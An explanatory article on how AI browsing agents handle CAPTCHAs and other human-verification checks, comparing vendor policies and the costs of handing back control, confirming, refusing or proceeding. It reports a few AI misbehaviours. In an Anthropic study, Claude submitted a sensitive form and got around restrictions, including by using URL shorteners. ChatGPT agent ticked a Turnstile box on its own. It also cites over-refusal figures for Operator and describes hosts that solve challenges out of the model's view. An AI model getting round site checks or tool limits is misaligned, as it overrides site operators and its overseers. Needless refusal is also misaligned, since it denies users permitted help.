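# What AI agents should do at a CAPTCHA: hand back control, refuse or proceed

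## What a human-verification challenge is and where an agent's response is decided

A human-verification challenge is any check a website uses to try to admit people and stop automated visitors. The most familiar kind is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), which gives the visitor a visible task, such as typing distorted letters, picking out the photographs with traffic lights, or ticking a box. Most people know it from login pages, sign-up forms, online polls and checkouts.

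A browsing agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task for its user, such as filling in a form or booking a hotel. These agents now encounter human-verification challenges, which are meant to block software and admit people. Because a browsing agent is software acting for a person, its developer has to decide whether it should return control to the user, refuse to continue, or complete the check itself.

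### What challenges guard against and how they work

The site operator, the person or organisation that runs the website and sets up the challenge, usually worries about abuse that is profitable only in bulk. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on site after site), large-scale scraping, fraud and the probing of sites for security holes. Operators also worry about fake accounts. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of a large share of the world's websites, blocked over a million automated sign-ups on its own registration page in a single month of 2023 (Wolters, Guerreiro and Martinetti, *Cloudflare is free of CAPTCHAs; Turnstile is free for everyone*).

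Plenty of automated traffic is harmless. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) draw on industry figures to put bots at 30 to 50% of web traffic and "bad bots" at about 14%. The other bots include search-engine indexers, uptime monitors and accessibility checkers. Site operators could once keep a short list of well-behaved crawlers and block everything else. Fayolle and colleagues point out that this no longer works as well, because an operator may want to block crawlers that collect AI training data but admit some agents. A challenge is a poor tool for this because it separates people from software, so it groups an agent running an errand for a paying customer with the unwanted bots.

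The oldest challenges require the visitor to type distorted letters. After machine learning programs became able to read the letters, image puzzles replaced many of these challenges. Cloudflare's *How CAPTCHAs work* describes a version of Google's reCAPTCHA in which the visitor sees nine or sixteen squares and selects those that contain, say, a street sign. The answer passes if it matches what most other people chose.

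The "I'm not a robot" checkbox mostly tests the browser and the session. Any script can click a box, so the click alone proves almost nothing. reCAPTCHA also tracks the cursor's path to the box and may check the browser's cookies and the device's history. If those signals leave doubt, an image puzzle follows. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs a series of small tests inside the browser to establish that it is genuine and has nothing odd about it. Wolters and colleagues write that "the actual act of checking a box isn't important" and that the data Turnstile gathers around the click matters instead.

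Checks that run in the background may not need even a click. reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing. It gives each session a score from 0.0 (probably a bot) to 1.0 (probably a person), with a default cut-off of 0.5, and the site operator decides how to handle a low score, for example with an extra login step or a block. Cloudflare's *Turnstile widgets* describes three modes for Turnstile. One is invisible, one shows only a loading spinner, and the "managed" mode, which Cloudflare recommends, shows a box to tick if more checks are needed after the first tests. None of them shows images or text to decipher.

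Operators have a commercial reason to prefer silent verification, since puzzles drive customers away. Cloudflare said that roughly 15% of people give up on a CAPTCHA puzzle, though it was promoting a replacement at the time. Visible tasks are still in use, however. When Google folded reCAPTCHA into a broader product called Fraud Defense in April 2026, it kept silent verification for most users and added a QR code task for suspicious agent traffic, meant to bring a human into the loop. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) also describes controls that let an operator admit some agents and block others, partly by the identity an agent presents. Agents can now present that identity with a cryptographic signature.

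### How often a visitor sees a task at all

Ousat and colleagues crawled the landing pages of sites on a February 2026 list of the web's most visited, searching for scripts from four human-verification services. Of 350,174 pages, 35,786 (about one in ten) had at least one. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those. The older reCAPTCHA v2, which includes the checkbox, made up 25%, Turnstile 5%, and hCaptcha, a checkbox-and-puzzle service, 3%.

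The total is a lower bound, because the crawl visited only home pages and operators tend to put challenges on sign-up, login and checkout pages. It also counts what a page loads, whether or not the site acts on the result. The researchers rely more on the ratios between services than on the totals. The ratios may still somewhat overstate the use of reCAPTCHA v3, because sites have reason to load a check that scores a whole session on every page, while a checkbox appears beside a form.

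Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has measured the same thing by counting page loads instead of sites. In Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, reCAPTCHA v2 appears on 8.5% of the pages people load under ordinary settings, but they interact with it on only about 0.1%. Of the reCAPTCHA v2 checks they complete, 59.5% never produce a puzzle. Turnstile appears on 5.2% of page loads, far above its share in the crawl, probably because Cloudflare also uses it on full-page checks that visitors meet before reaching a site. *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, gives Cloudflare's own count of how often it now serves these checks as 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. Most of them require no action from the visitor.

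These are mainly rates for people. An agent in a new browser with no cookies or history presumably gets the visible task more often. With Turnstile this is nearly by design, because Cloudflare asks for an interaction only when it detects potentially automated traffic. A Turnstile box shown to an agent, like the one OpenAI's ChatGPT agent clicked in July 2025, is therefore a sign that Cloudflare already suspects the session is automated. The reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox is not such a sign, because everyone who reaches the form gets it.

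Suppose a user asks an agent to book a campsite. The agent finds a free pitch, enters the booking details and clicks through to payment. If the reservation site uses reCAPTCHA v3, it scores the session at that moment without giving the agent anything to solve. If the score is 0.7, the payment page opens, but if it is 0.2, the site may require a code sent by email or the booking may fail. Either way, the agent has made no decision about the challenge, so a rule such as "never solve a CAPTCHA" does not apply. A stated policy, meaning what a developer has published about its agent's behaviour at a challenge, covers only challenges that appear on the screen unless it also deals with background checks.

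### The agent's loop

If the same booking includes a visible challenge, such as a box labelled "Verify you are human" just before payment, what happens next depends on how the agent works.

Most browsing agents run on a loop. Google's *Computer use*, a guide to building agents on Gemini models, divides the loop into four steps. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the browser. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, with a short note of its purpose. The application carries out the action in the browser. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the loop repeats until the task ends. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes much the same loop in five steps. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide for Claude, the developer's application also runs each call the model makes.

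The model proposes the click and other software performs it. In the campsite example, the checkbox is part of the screenshot the model receives, and ticking it is the same kind of action as pressing "Next". The basic loop doesn't distinguish the checkbox from the date field above it, so someone has to build that in if the agent is to treat them differently.

OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the browser, and one program can combine several actions with conditions and loops. The application still runs the code and can block it. But a safeguard that used to inspect one click at a time must then judge a whole script, and one line of that script could tick a verification box.

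### Four responses to the same box

Handing back means that the agent pauses and the user completes the challenge. The campsite agent stops at the box and alerts the user, who takes over the browser, ticks the box and returns control. The agent then continues to payment.

With confirmation, the user gives permission and the agent ticks the box. The agent might report that the site requires proof that the visitor is human and ask whether to go ahead. The user replies "yes" from a phone, and the agent clicks.

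Refusing means the agent declines to complete the challenge and ends that part of the task. It tells the user that it could not get past the verification step and may add the campsite's telephone number. The pitch remains unbooked unless the user acts.

Proceeding means the agent completes the challenge without asking the user and continues its task. The user may learn of this later from a log, or may not learn of it at all.

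Handing back and confirmation are easy to confuse because both interrupt the user, but a person ticks the box after handing back, while software ticks it after confirmation. AI developers' own wording often blurs the two. Google offers developers a sample instruction that forbids the model to solve CAPTCHAs "even if you are capable", but the same entry tells the model to ask the user to confirm before performing these actions. It is unclear whether the user or the model ticks the box once the user confirms. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind its first browsing agent, is similarly unclear when it says that the model "seeks user confirmation" for sensitive actions, including responding to CAPTCHA forms. The difference matters considerably to the site operator, who may be unable to tell confirmation from proceeding without asking because the operator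 can't see the conversation in which the user agreed.

### Four places where the response can be set

The first place an agent's response is decided is the model's training. OpenAI trained its 2025 model to ask before finalising tasks with effects outside the browser, such as placing an order or sending an email, and listed CAPTCHA forms among the points where the model seeks confirmation. At the campsite, a model with this training would ask the user instead of clicking. The trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is used, including in products that other companies build on it, but an unfamiliar page or a forceful instruction may override it. OpenAI also added safeguards in the surrounding system, reasoning that each layer would lower the risk a little further.

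A separate safety check can act next, after the model has proposed an action but before the browser carries it out. In Google's version, an internal safety system can mark the proposed action as allowed, requiring confirmation, or blocked. Google's example is a click that requires confirmation, with the explanation "Must check check-box". This could describe the campsite box, but the example does not specify what kind of checkbox it is. The seven built-in policy categories cover matters such as payments, account creation, cookie banners and legal terms, and none is specifically for human verification. Developers who want to be certain what the agent will do at a CAPTCHA have to write the rule themselves, which is presumably why Google supplies the sample instruction.

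The third place is the product the user sees, including its developer's instructions to the model and the controls it offers. Here the developer determines whether a verdict of "requires confirmation" leads to a question on the user's screen. Google's sample code for this step, a placeholder that developers are supposed to replace, prints the warning and then returns "continue" without waiting for anyone to respond. OpenAI's sample is stricter. It stops the run when a safety check is pending, and OpenAI advises adding human approval only if the application can handle it.

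Handing back control depends on the interface more than any other response does. A model can stop at the checkbox and ask for help, but the user can tick it only if the product gives them access to the live browser. OpenAI's demonstration, which uses a fictional reservation, lets the user watch the browser, take control, return it or stop the run. Google shows developers how to add a tool that lets the model yield to the user when an action is unsafe or ambiguous. If a product has no such control, the agent can only ask for confirmation, refuse or proceed, whatever response the model's training favours.

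A proposed click passes through these three places in sequence, so the most cautious one usually determines whether it happens. If the model proposes ticking the campsite box, the safety check can still hold the click back, and the application can decline to perform it. If the model refuses, the later stages have no click to approve. Someone watching an agent stop at a box or tick it therefore often cannot tell which stage was responsible.

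The fourth place is the browser host, which is outside this sequence. Many developers rent a browser from a host, a company that supplies remote browsers for agents, instead of running one themselves; OpenAI lists Browserbase and Browser Use among the services its developers can connect. Some hosts handle challenges themselves. *OpenAI Computer Use*, a page from the browser host Steel, presents CAPTCHA solving as an option that the developer selects when opening a browser session, and adds that such options do not change the agent loop. In the campsite booking, the box could therefore be gone before the application takes its next screenshot. The model would then propose the payment click with no sign in its inputs that a challenge had appeared. Because it would never propose ticking the box, neither its training nor the safety check would affect how the challenge was handled.

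## Handing control back to the user

Site operators use CAPTCHAs to find out whether a person is present. When a browsing agent hands one back to the user, a person completes it, so the site gets a true answer. The agent's developer does not have to guess whether the operator would object to software completing it. The task can also still finish, which is usually not possible if the agent refuses.

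Handing back control can also help the user catch the agent's mistakes. A user who takes over to tick a box just before payment sees the dates and price the agent has entered. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, the company's first browsing agent, with its safeguards removed. On 100 typical requests, Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of those were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

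### Takeover mode, step by step

OpenAI calls its version of handing back "takeover mode". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how it worked when the product launched to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States:

1. The user describes a task, and Operator starts on it in a remote browser of its own.
2. At a login, a request for payment details or a CAPTCHA, Operator asks the user to take over. OpenAI trained it to do this unprompted, and the user can also take control at any other point.
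3. The user operates the remote browser directly. During this time Operator does not collect or screenshot what the user enters.
4. The user returns control, and Operator carries on with the task.

The third step matters because the model sees the page only through screenshots. Without them, it cannot see which pictures the user picked or what password they typed. When screenshots resume, it sees the result, such as the payment page or a second puzzle. OpenAI presents this as a privacy safeguard for passwords and card numbers, but its promise covers only what the user enters. The model can presumably see anything still on the screen when control returns.

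When a user takes over, a person answers the challenge, but the checkbox still tests the agent's browser. A user who ticks it remotely may therefore still get a puzzle or fail. If the site relies on a background check, there is no challenge for the user to complete.

Handing back control also depends on the agent stopping when it should. OpenAI tested a related behaviour, whether Operator asks permission before risky actions such as purchases, emails and deletions. On 607 test tasks in 20 risk categories, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. This figure may not apply to CAPTCHAs.

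### Two descriptions on the same day

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI promised on its product page that users would take over at CAPTCHAs, but wrote on its research page about the underlying model that CAPTCHAs required user confirmation.

Takeover mode and user confirmation are different designs. The product page lists takeover mode as the safeguard for entering sensitive information and user confirmation as the one for significant actions, such as submitting an order.

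Asking the user for confirmation requires only a "yes" button, not a live browser, but the model must be able and willing to solve the CAPTCHA itself. A user can reasonably approve an order, because the user pays if it is wrong, but a CAPTCHA protects the site operator, and the user cannot give permission on the operator's behalf.

Loose wording is the most likely explanation for the mismatch. The two pages differ in the same way about logins, where the user takes over according to the product page but only has to confirm according to the research page. Still, a developer who had read only the research page would have had good reason to build a yes-or-no prompt, which is what OpenAI later recommended to developers.

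### What OpenAI has said since

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent and added a note about the change to the launch page. The note does not state whether the rule on CAPTCHAs still applies. That same month, the new agent ticked a Turnstile box itself.

OpenAI has been more specific with developers who build their own agents on its models. Its current guidance, as OpenAI sets it out, sorts risky actions into three levels:

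- **Hand-off required.** The user must take over for the final step of a password change, and for bypassing a safety barrier such as an HTTPS warning (the browser's alert that a connection may be insecure) or a paywall.
- **Always confirm at action time.** The agent must ask immediately before it acts. Solving CAPTCHAs is on this list, along with deleting data, installing software and confirming financial transactions.
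- **Pre-approval can be enough.** If the user's original request allowed it, the agent can go ahead without asking again. This covers logging in to a site the user named and passing an age check.

OpenAI's developer guidance lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA if the user confirms when it appears, but the user cannot authorise CAPTCHAs in advance for the whole task. It is hard to find a principle that explains why paywalls are on the first list and CAPTCHAs on the second, since both protect the site operator. The rule for logins has loosened even more. Operator required the user to take over at a login, but under the developer guidance, permission in the original request can be enough.

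The guidance also lets an agent group several imminent risky actions into one question. At the campsite, a single "yes" could cover both the verification box and the payment. OpenAI requires the question to explain each risk, but a user who is thinking about the price may not give the box much thought.

OpenAI had CAPTCHAs on the same list in June 2026, so the rule did not change in the second half of the year. Its advice on enforcement became firmer, and by December it was telling developers to build the confirmation rules into their own software because instructions to the model do not replace software controls.

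All of this is meant for developers and does not settle what OpenAI's own consumer products should do at a CAPTCHA, including ChatGPT agent and Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025. The closest thing to a stated policy for those products is the January 2025 promise, which OpenAI made about a product it has since retired.

### Google's confirmation rule

When Google's safety system returns the verdict "require confirmation", the developer's application has to ask the user to confirm the action. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives payments, health and financial records, messages and file changes as examples of actions that need confirmation, but does not list CAPTCHAs among them. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation.

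Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, a guide to the same feature for cloud customers, does include a worked example with a CAPTCHA. The model's output includes a report that Google has detected unusual traffic and a proposed click on the "I'm not a robot" box. The verdict is "require confirmation". Read on its own, the accompanying message describes handing control back, because it asks the user to complete the challenge and any steps that follow.

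The accompanying sample code instead prints the message and the question "Do you wish to proceed?" If the user types "yes", the program clicks the box. The sample opens a visible browser window, so the user could tick the box first, but the code does not wait for that or check whether it happened.

This example probably also explains the unnamed checkbox in the main Gemini guide, since the click there has exactly the same coordinates.

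Elsewhere in its guide, Google Cloud lists bypassing CAPTCHAs among the activities that violate Google's terms and policies. It also reprints the sample instruction that forbids the model to solve them. For prohibited actions such as solving CAPTCHAs, the same instruction has the model tell the user what is required and ask for "their confirmation to proceed". A developer who follows the prohibition will build an agent that hands the CAPTCHA to the user, but one who copies the code will build an agent that asks the user for confirmation.

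One of the seven built-in safety policies in Google's Gemini guide explicitly "requires user takeover" for cookie banners and privacy prompts.

Developers can switch some of these policies off. This option predates June 2026, when it is sometimes said to have been introduced. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's documentation, records that on 25 June Google renamed the setting from "safety_policy_overrides" to "disabled_safety_policies". Google also added a warning that an override does not guarantee that the agent can skip a confirmation, and that applications must still handle the safety system's decisions.

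None of the seven policies mentions CAPTCHAs, so developers can't turn off confirmation for CAPTCHAs specifically. They might still remove a pause that happened to occur at or before one. For example, if a developer disables the account-creation policy, an agent could continue through a sign-up form without pausing and reach the CAPTCHA with no user watching.

### Amazon's takeover

Amazon also points developers towards a human at a CAPTCHA, more clearly than OpenAI or Google does. Nova Act is its service for building agents that do repetitive browser work for businesses. *Nova Act SDK*, the documentation for the developer toolkit, separates "human approval" from "UI takeover". For an approval, a reviewer gets a screenshot and chooses between options such as "approve" and "reject". Amazon's example is an expense report. For a takeover, a person controls the live browser with mouse and keyboard,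 and Amazon's example is solving CAPTCHAs. The Nova Act user guide also puts CAPTCHA resolution under takeover.

Amazon supplies only the pattern, so developers have to build the takeover into their own workflows. The person who takes over, also described as a "human operator" or supervisor, may be an employee of the company running the agent who doesn't know the customer whose account is open. The completed CAPTCHA still correctly indicates that a human is present, though that person may not be the customer.

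### What it costs in time

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. A reCAPTCHA checkbox took them about 3.1 to 4.9 seconds and a reCAPTCHA image puzzle about 15 to 26 seconds. They got the image puzzles right about 81% of the time.

Mozilla's figure for Firefox users supplies the mix: 59.5% of completed checks involve no puzzle, which leaves 40.5% that do. The average time for one check is then:

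- at the fast end, (0.595 × 3.1) + (0.405 × 15), or about 8 seconds;
- at the slow end, (0.595 × 4.9) + (0.405 × 26), or about 13 seconds.

If an agent's browser always gets a puzzle, and the user retries after each failure, the time rises to between 15 ÷ 0.81 and 26 ÷ 0.81 seconds, or roughly 19 to 32 seconds. Someone whose agent meets ten challenges a day would spend between 80 seconds and a little over five minutes solving them.

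The interruption probably takes the user longer than the puzzle. The user has to notice the alert, open the live browser and work out what the agent was doing. Assuming, without a measurement, that this takes 30 seconds, ten challenges add five minutes to the solving time. Asking for confirmation instead would save little of this, because the user still has to notice and understand the question. It would save the solving time, on average 8 to 13 seconds per check under Mozilla's mix, less the moment it takes to press "yes". For most users, that is a weak reason to prefer confirmation.

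### A human passes the check and software uses the site

A site operator may object that handing back control meets the CAPTCHA's literal requirement but defeats its purpose, because software resumes using the site moments after a person passes the check.

The case for handing back control depends on what the CAPTCHA protects. If the operator wants to prevent bulk abuse, handing back control keeps most of the protection, because a person still has to spend time on each challenge. At 19 to 32 seconds each, 10,000 fake accounts would take roughly 50 to 90 hours of human work. The campsite agent makes one booking for one paying customer, who was there to tick the box, so the operator loses very little and may gain a sale.

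The defence is much weaker where one pass opens the whole site, as with the full-page checks that Cloudflare shows before a visitor gets in. After the user ticks the box once, the agent could read thousands of pages faster than any person. The user's answer was true when given, but the site's owner can learn almost nothing from it about the traffic that follows. When OpenAI launched Operator, it barred users from misleading others about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent. Ticking the box and then letting an agent read for an hour comes uncomfortably close to that. Even after a handback, the site's owner would need some other sign, such as an agent signature, to know what is now using the session.

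### Runs that nobody is watching

An agent looking for campground cancellations at three in the morning will stop at a CAPTCHA and wait for the user to wake up, and by then someone else may have booked the campsite. OpenAI advertised Operator as able to run several tasks at once. Running more tasks makes a stall more likely, and a user with six underway could end up mainly responding to alerts.

An agent that asks for confirmation before proceeding also has to wait if the user is away. The delay is therefore an argument for proceeding without asking. It gives little reason to prefer confirmation to handing back control, except that saying "yes" from a phone is easier than solving a CAPTCHA on one.

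To reduce the disruption, OpenAI advises developers to have an agent complete as much of a task as possible before it interrupts, so that the user comes back to a form with one step left. This doesn't help when the CAPTCHA is on the first page, or when the site discards the form after a few minutes. A business can put someone on duty to take over, as Amazon's design assumes, but an individual usually can't. The delay hardly matters for a weekly grocery order, but it can lose the user a booking when a cancelled slot stays open for only ten minutes.

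### Users who cannot solve the puzzle

Handing back control does not work for some disabled users. A blind person may rely on an agent because websites are hard to operate, but cannot pick out the squares that contain a street sign when the agent hands back the CAPTCHA. Takeover itself may add a barrier if the product shows the remote browser as a video stream, because a screen reader, which reads a page's text aloud, may find no text in the stream. This is awkward for OpenAI in particular, because at launch it presented Operator as a way to improve access to public services and announced work with the City of Stockton on enrolling residents.

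When a user cannot solve a CAPTCHA, it would be better if the site operator used a check without a puzzle, such as Turnstile, but the user cannot make that change while filling in a form. A friend or carer can take over the browser if one is around, but the user then loses the independence that the agent was supposed to provide.

Asking for confirmation lets an agent help a user who can't see the CAPTCHA. If the user decides to go on, the agent solves it, as a sighted friend would if asked. When one person is running a single errand, the site operator is hardly worse off than if the friend had solved it.

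An agent cannot tell which users need it to solve CAPTCHAs because of a disability, and asking for proof would be intrusive. If users only have to say that they need this help, anyone can get it. A developer could reasonably accept that and hand back control by default, but offer a setting that lets the agent proceed if the user confirms at each CAPTCHA. OpenAI's guidance for developers already permits such a setting. Google's sample instruction does not, if read as a prohibition, and Amazon's takeover relies on the person who steps in being able to see the screen.

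## Refusing to complete the challenge

If the campsite agent refuses at the verification box, the user doesn't get a booking, so the case for refusing has to rest on other people's interests, mainly the site operator's. The operator installed the challenge to keep software out, and the user cannot waive that restriction.

A CAPTCHA may be the only way some website operators can enforce a restriction on bots. The usual alternative is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that bots are asked to avoid. Bots can ignore it, and Fayolle and colleagues report that web agents often do. They add that artists, hobbyists and beginners who run websites often don't know about the file, or can't edit it because of their hosting provider. If agents complete these operators' CAPTCHAs anyway, the operators have few other ways to object.

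The operator's intent is less clear, because the CAPTCHA comes with no explanation. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file listing what agents may do on a site's pages. The paper classes CAPTCHAs as a means of "Blocking malicious agents" and treats permission for page actions as a separate need. On that view, the campsite owner may not mind an agent that books one pitch for one guest.

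The agent can't ask the site's owner. If it refuses when the owner wouldn't have minded, the user loses a booking but knows about it and can complain. If it proceeds when the owner would have minded, it overrides the owner's decision, and the owner may never find out. This is a better argument for refusing than the claim that every CAPTCHA means "no agents".

### What the agent cannot see

The CAPTCHA in front of the campsite payment may be identical to one that protects a login page from credential stuffing. Ousat and colleagues cite a count by the security company Akamai of 193 billion credential stuffing attempts in 2024.

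An agent can tell a login from a checkout by reading the text around the CAPTCHA, but it cannot see recent attacks on the site or whether the person giving instructions owns the account. A thief with a stolen password can type "log in to my account and check the balance" as easily as the owner can. Refusing protects slightly better against the thief than handing back control, because a thief who is given control can complete the CAPTCHA. But most of that advantage disappears if the thief can complete the CAPTCHA anyway and then restart the agent.

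Recent evidence also suggests that capable models misjudge barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, and none of its four categories concerns CAPTCHAs. But a model that decides site by site whether a CAPTCHA matters has to make the same kind of judgment that went wrong in these cases.

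The URL-shortener cases are also a problem for defenders of a fixed rule. Claude already had a limit in that tool and found a way around it. Enforcing a rule against completing CAPTCHAs would require software outside the model as well as training.

### A rule that outsiders can check

An auditor can check a developer's rule of "never complete a CAPTCHA" by sending the agent to a test site and reading the log. Any completed CAPTCHA is a violation. If the rule is "complete a CAPTCHA when the site operator would not mind", the auditor has to work out what each operator wanted, and two auditors may well disagree. The fixed rule also helps users, who know in advance where the agent will stop and can plan around it.

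The rule does not reach background checks, however, and its wording needs care, because "solving", "completing" and "bypassing" a CAPTCHA can mean different things.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic prohibits Claude from "bypassing captchas" in Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's own browser. The rule appears in *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, an undated help page current in December 2026, which also prohibits stock trading, inputting sensitive data and scraping facial images.

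The natural reading is that Claude may not complete a CAPTCHA at all. But Anthropic doesn't define "bypassing", and someone could argue that ticking a box as instructed completes the CAPTCHA rather than bypassing it. "Prohibited" also may not mean "never". Inputting sensitive data is on the same list, yet elsewhere on the page Anthropic says Claude must get the user's confirmation before entering sensitive information. Anthropic does not offer that exception for CAPTCHAs.

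The help page doesn't specify what Claude should do after it stops. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can use the same extension, is also undated but states that at a login page or CAPTCHA, Claude "pauses and asks you to handle it manually". The two statements are consistent if Claude may not complete the CAPTCHA but the user may. On that reading, Anthropic's policy is closer to handing back control than to refusing outright, although Anthropic describes the handover explicitly only for Claude Code.

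Handing back control is also simpler with Claude than it was with OpenAI's Operator. Claude works in a visible Chrome window that shares the user's logins, so the user can click the checkbox without taking over a remote browser. The checkbox then tests the browser the user normally uses.

Anthropic makes the user responsible for respecting websites' terms of service, "including any restrictions on automated access". A site's terms may forbid agents even if the site never shows a CAPTCHA. The CAPTCHA rule doesn't apply there, so the user has to check the terms.

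Developers who build their own agents on Claude get less guidance. The security section of Anthropic's guide to the computer use tool is mainly about prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks the model into following an attacker's instructions. The security section of *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's guide to a newer tool for working inside web pages, discusses similar risks and recommends human confirmation for actions that change an account. Neither section has a rule for CAPTCHAs or other bot checks, so a developer who wants Claude to stop at a CAPTCHA should build that in.

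With these tools, a single response from Claude can contain several actions, as GPT-6 Astra's scripts can. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to check before each one.

### Perplexity and Comet

Perplexity, the AI search company, released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. It appears to have published no rule on what Comet's agent should do at a CAPTCHA. The AI Agent Index's independent profile, *Comet*, records none. It lists user-approval requirements as "Not applicable" and notes that the agent "doesn't seem to pause for user feedback", although the user can pause or stop it at any time. The reviewers had not seen Comet ask for approval, but they were unsure whether it ever does.

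Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity, in a dispute with Cloudflare, argued that assistants fetching a page at a user's request should not face the restrictions that sites place on crawlers. That argument is about fetching pages and can't easily be read as a policy on completing CAPTCHAs. Outsiders have no published rule for judging whether Comet is wrong to complete a CAPTCHA or to give up at one.

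### Why an agent stopped

When an agent stops at an image puzzle and the booking fails, the agent may have refused because of a rule, tried the puzzle and failed, or paused for a user who never took over. All three cases look much the same to the site operator.

In a widely reported case from September 2026, an AI agent failed a CAPTCHA rather than refusing it. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported on 11 September that a CAPTCHA had stumped a bot described in an Anthropic cybersecurity report. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller account, in which a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly and doubted its answers until the challenge expired.

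That model was trying to get past the CAPTCHA, so the episode is not evidence that Claude refuses. It is also poor evidence about Claude in Chrome. If the transcript came from the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported on that month, the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic says it includes in its released models.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested models from 2025 on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that challenges kept timing out. A model that always refused could not have scored 60%, so these results suggest that the ban on "bypassing captchas" is a rule of Anthropic's product and that Claude models don't always refuse when developers use them elsewhere.

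The difference between refusing a CAPTCHA and failing one matters to anyone relying on an agent to stay out of a site. An agent that fails CAPTCHAs may start passing them when its developer installs a better model, but one that refuses should keep refusing after the upgrade, as long as the developer keeps the rule against solving them.

Sometimes the agent never reaches the page. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests in September 2026 in which Claude Code tried to fetch web pages. Anthropic's blocklist stopped it from requesting pages from Reddit and the BBC. CNN's server rejected a request labeled as coming from Claude but answered an ordinary one. Booking.com's page came back blank, and when Saxton requested it directly, the site's firewall returned a bot challenge. Only the Booking.com case involved a challenge, and none of the cases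 shows Claude declining to complete one, though a user might describe them all as Claude refusing to open a page.

A log of the agent's actions usually shows whether it refused the CAPTCHA, failed it or handed it to the user. After a refusal, the log should show a message to the user and no attempt at the CAPTCHA, while after a failure it should show clicks on the puzzle, perhaps over several rounds. If the agent invited the user to finish by hand, the log should show a pause, and the task can resume once the user has helped. If the product gives the user no way to take over, the invitation amounts to a refusal.

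### Lawful tasks on the user's own accounts

Suppose a user asks an agent to download a year of electricity bills from the user's own account, and a CAPTCHA appears. The user is entitled to the bills, and no one is being defrauded. Parvez (2026) points out in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that websites can mistake agents for scrapers, which may have happened here. Many agents are meant for this sort of errand. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents the extension as working through the user's "existing logins".

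Those existing logins also weaken the objection, because the user has often signed in and passed any challenge at the login page before the agent starts. If another CAPTCHA appears later, the user can probably clear it in well under a minute. Owning the account gives the user a right to the bills, but that right doesn't necessarily require the electricity company to let software collect them.

The objection is strong against an agent that refuses and ends the task when it could have asked for help. It is much weaker against Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Code, where the agent stops and the user finishes. It is still strong when users can't solve the CAPTCHA or aren't there, and a developer who insists on refusal has little to offer them.

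### Tools without such a rule

A user whose agent keeps refusing may switch to one that will complete the challenge. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents, found no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, and found that some are "explicitly designed to bypass anti-bot protections and mimic human browsing". If enough users switched, site operators would face the same automated traffic from products with fewer safeguards.

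We can only guess how many users would switch browsers. Someone ordering groceries will probably tick the box rather than switch, so the risk of losing users is greatest among people who run agents unattended or on many sites. The argument is also too broad, because a developer could use it to justify dropping any safeguard that a competitor lacks.

Determined abusers don't need a mainstream agent. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, commercial CAPTCHA-solving services had a 100% success rate against defences that rely on visible challenges. Refusal by Claude or ChatGPT won't stop people who use those services. At most, it has the modest benefit of keeping a popular consumer product from becoming another way to get past CAPTCHAs.

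### Cautious training and harmless requests

Training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse things it should do. OpenAI launched its Operator agent in January 2025 with refusals tuned to be "especially cautious". On OpenAI's standard test set, Operator over-refused on 45% of prompts, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

The extra caution made Operator safer only on the harder set, where it avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On the standard set, both models avoided them 100% of the time.

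OpenAI wrote the standard set for ChatGPT, so the over-refusal figures measure replies to chat prompts, not behaviour at a CAPTCHA. They also can't be attributed to any single rule, because OpenAI was training Operator to refuse illegal purchases, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions at the same time. The figures date from launch and don't show how often current agents over-refuse.

The history is a reason to keep a CAPTCHA rule narrow. A developer can have software check for a challenge before each click without changing the model's general willingness to help. The drawback is that such a rule, unlike one trained into the model, doesn't carry over when other companies use the model in their products.

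## Completing the challenge and carrying on

If the campsite agent ticks the verification box and goes on to payment, the user gets the booking without doing anything more. People who defend this argue that the user is free to book a pitch, could have ticked the box themselves, and has asked software to make the booking instead.

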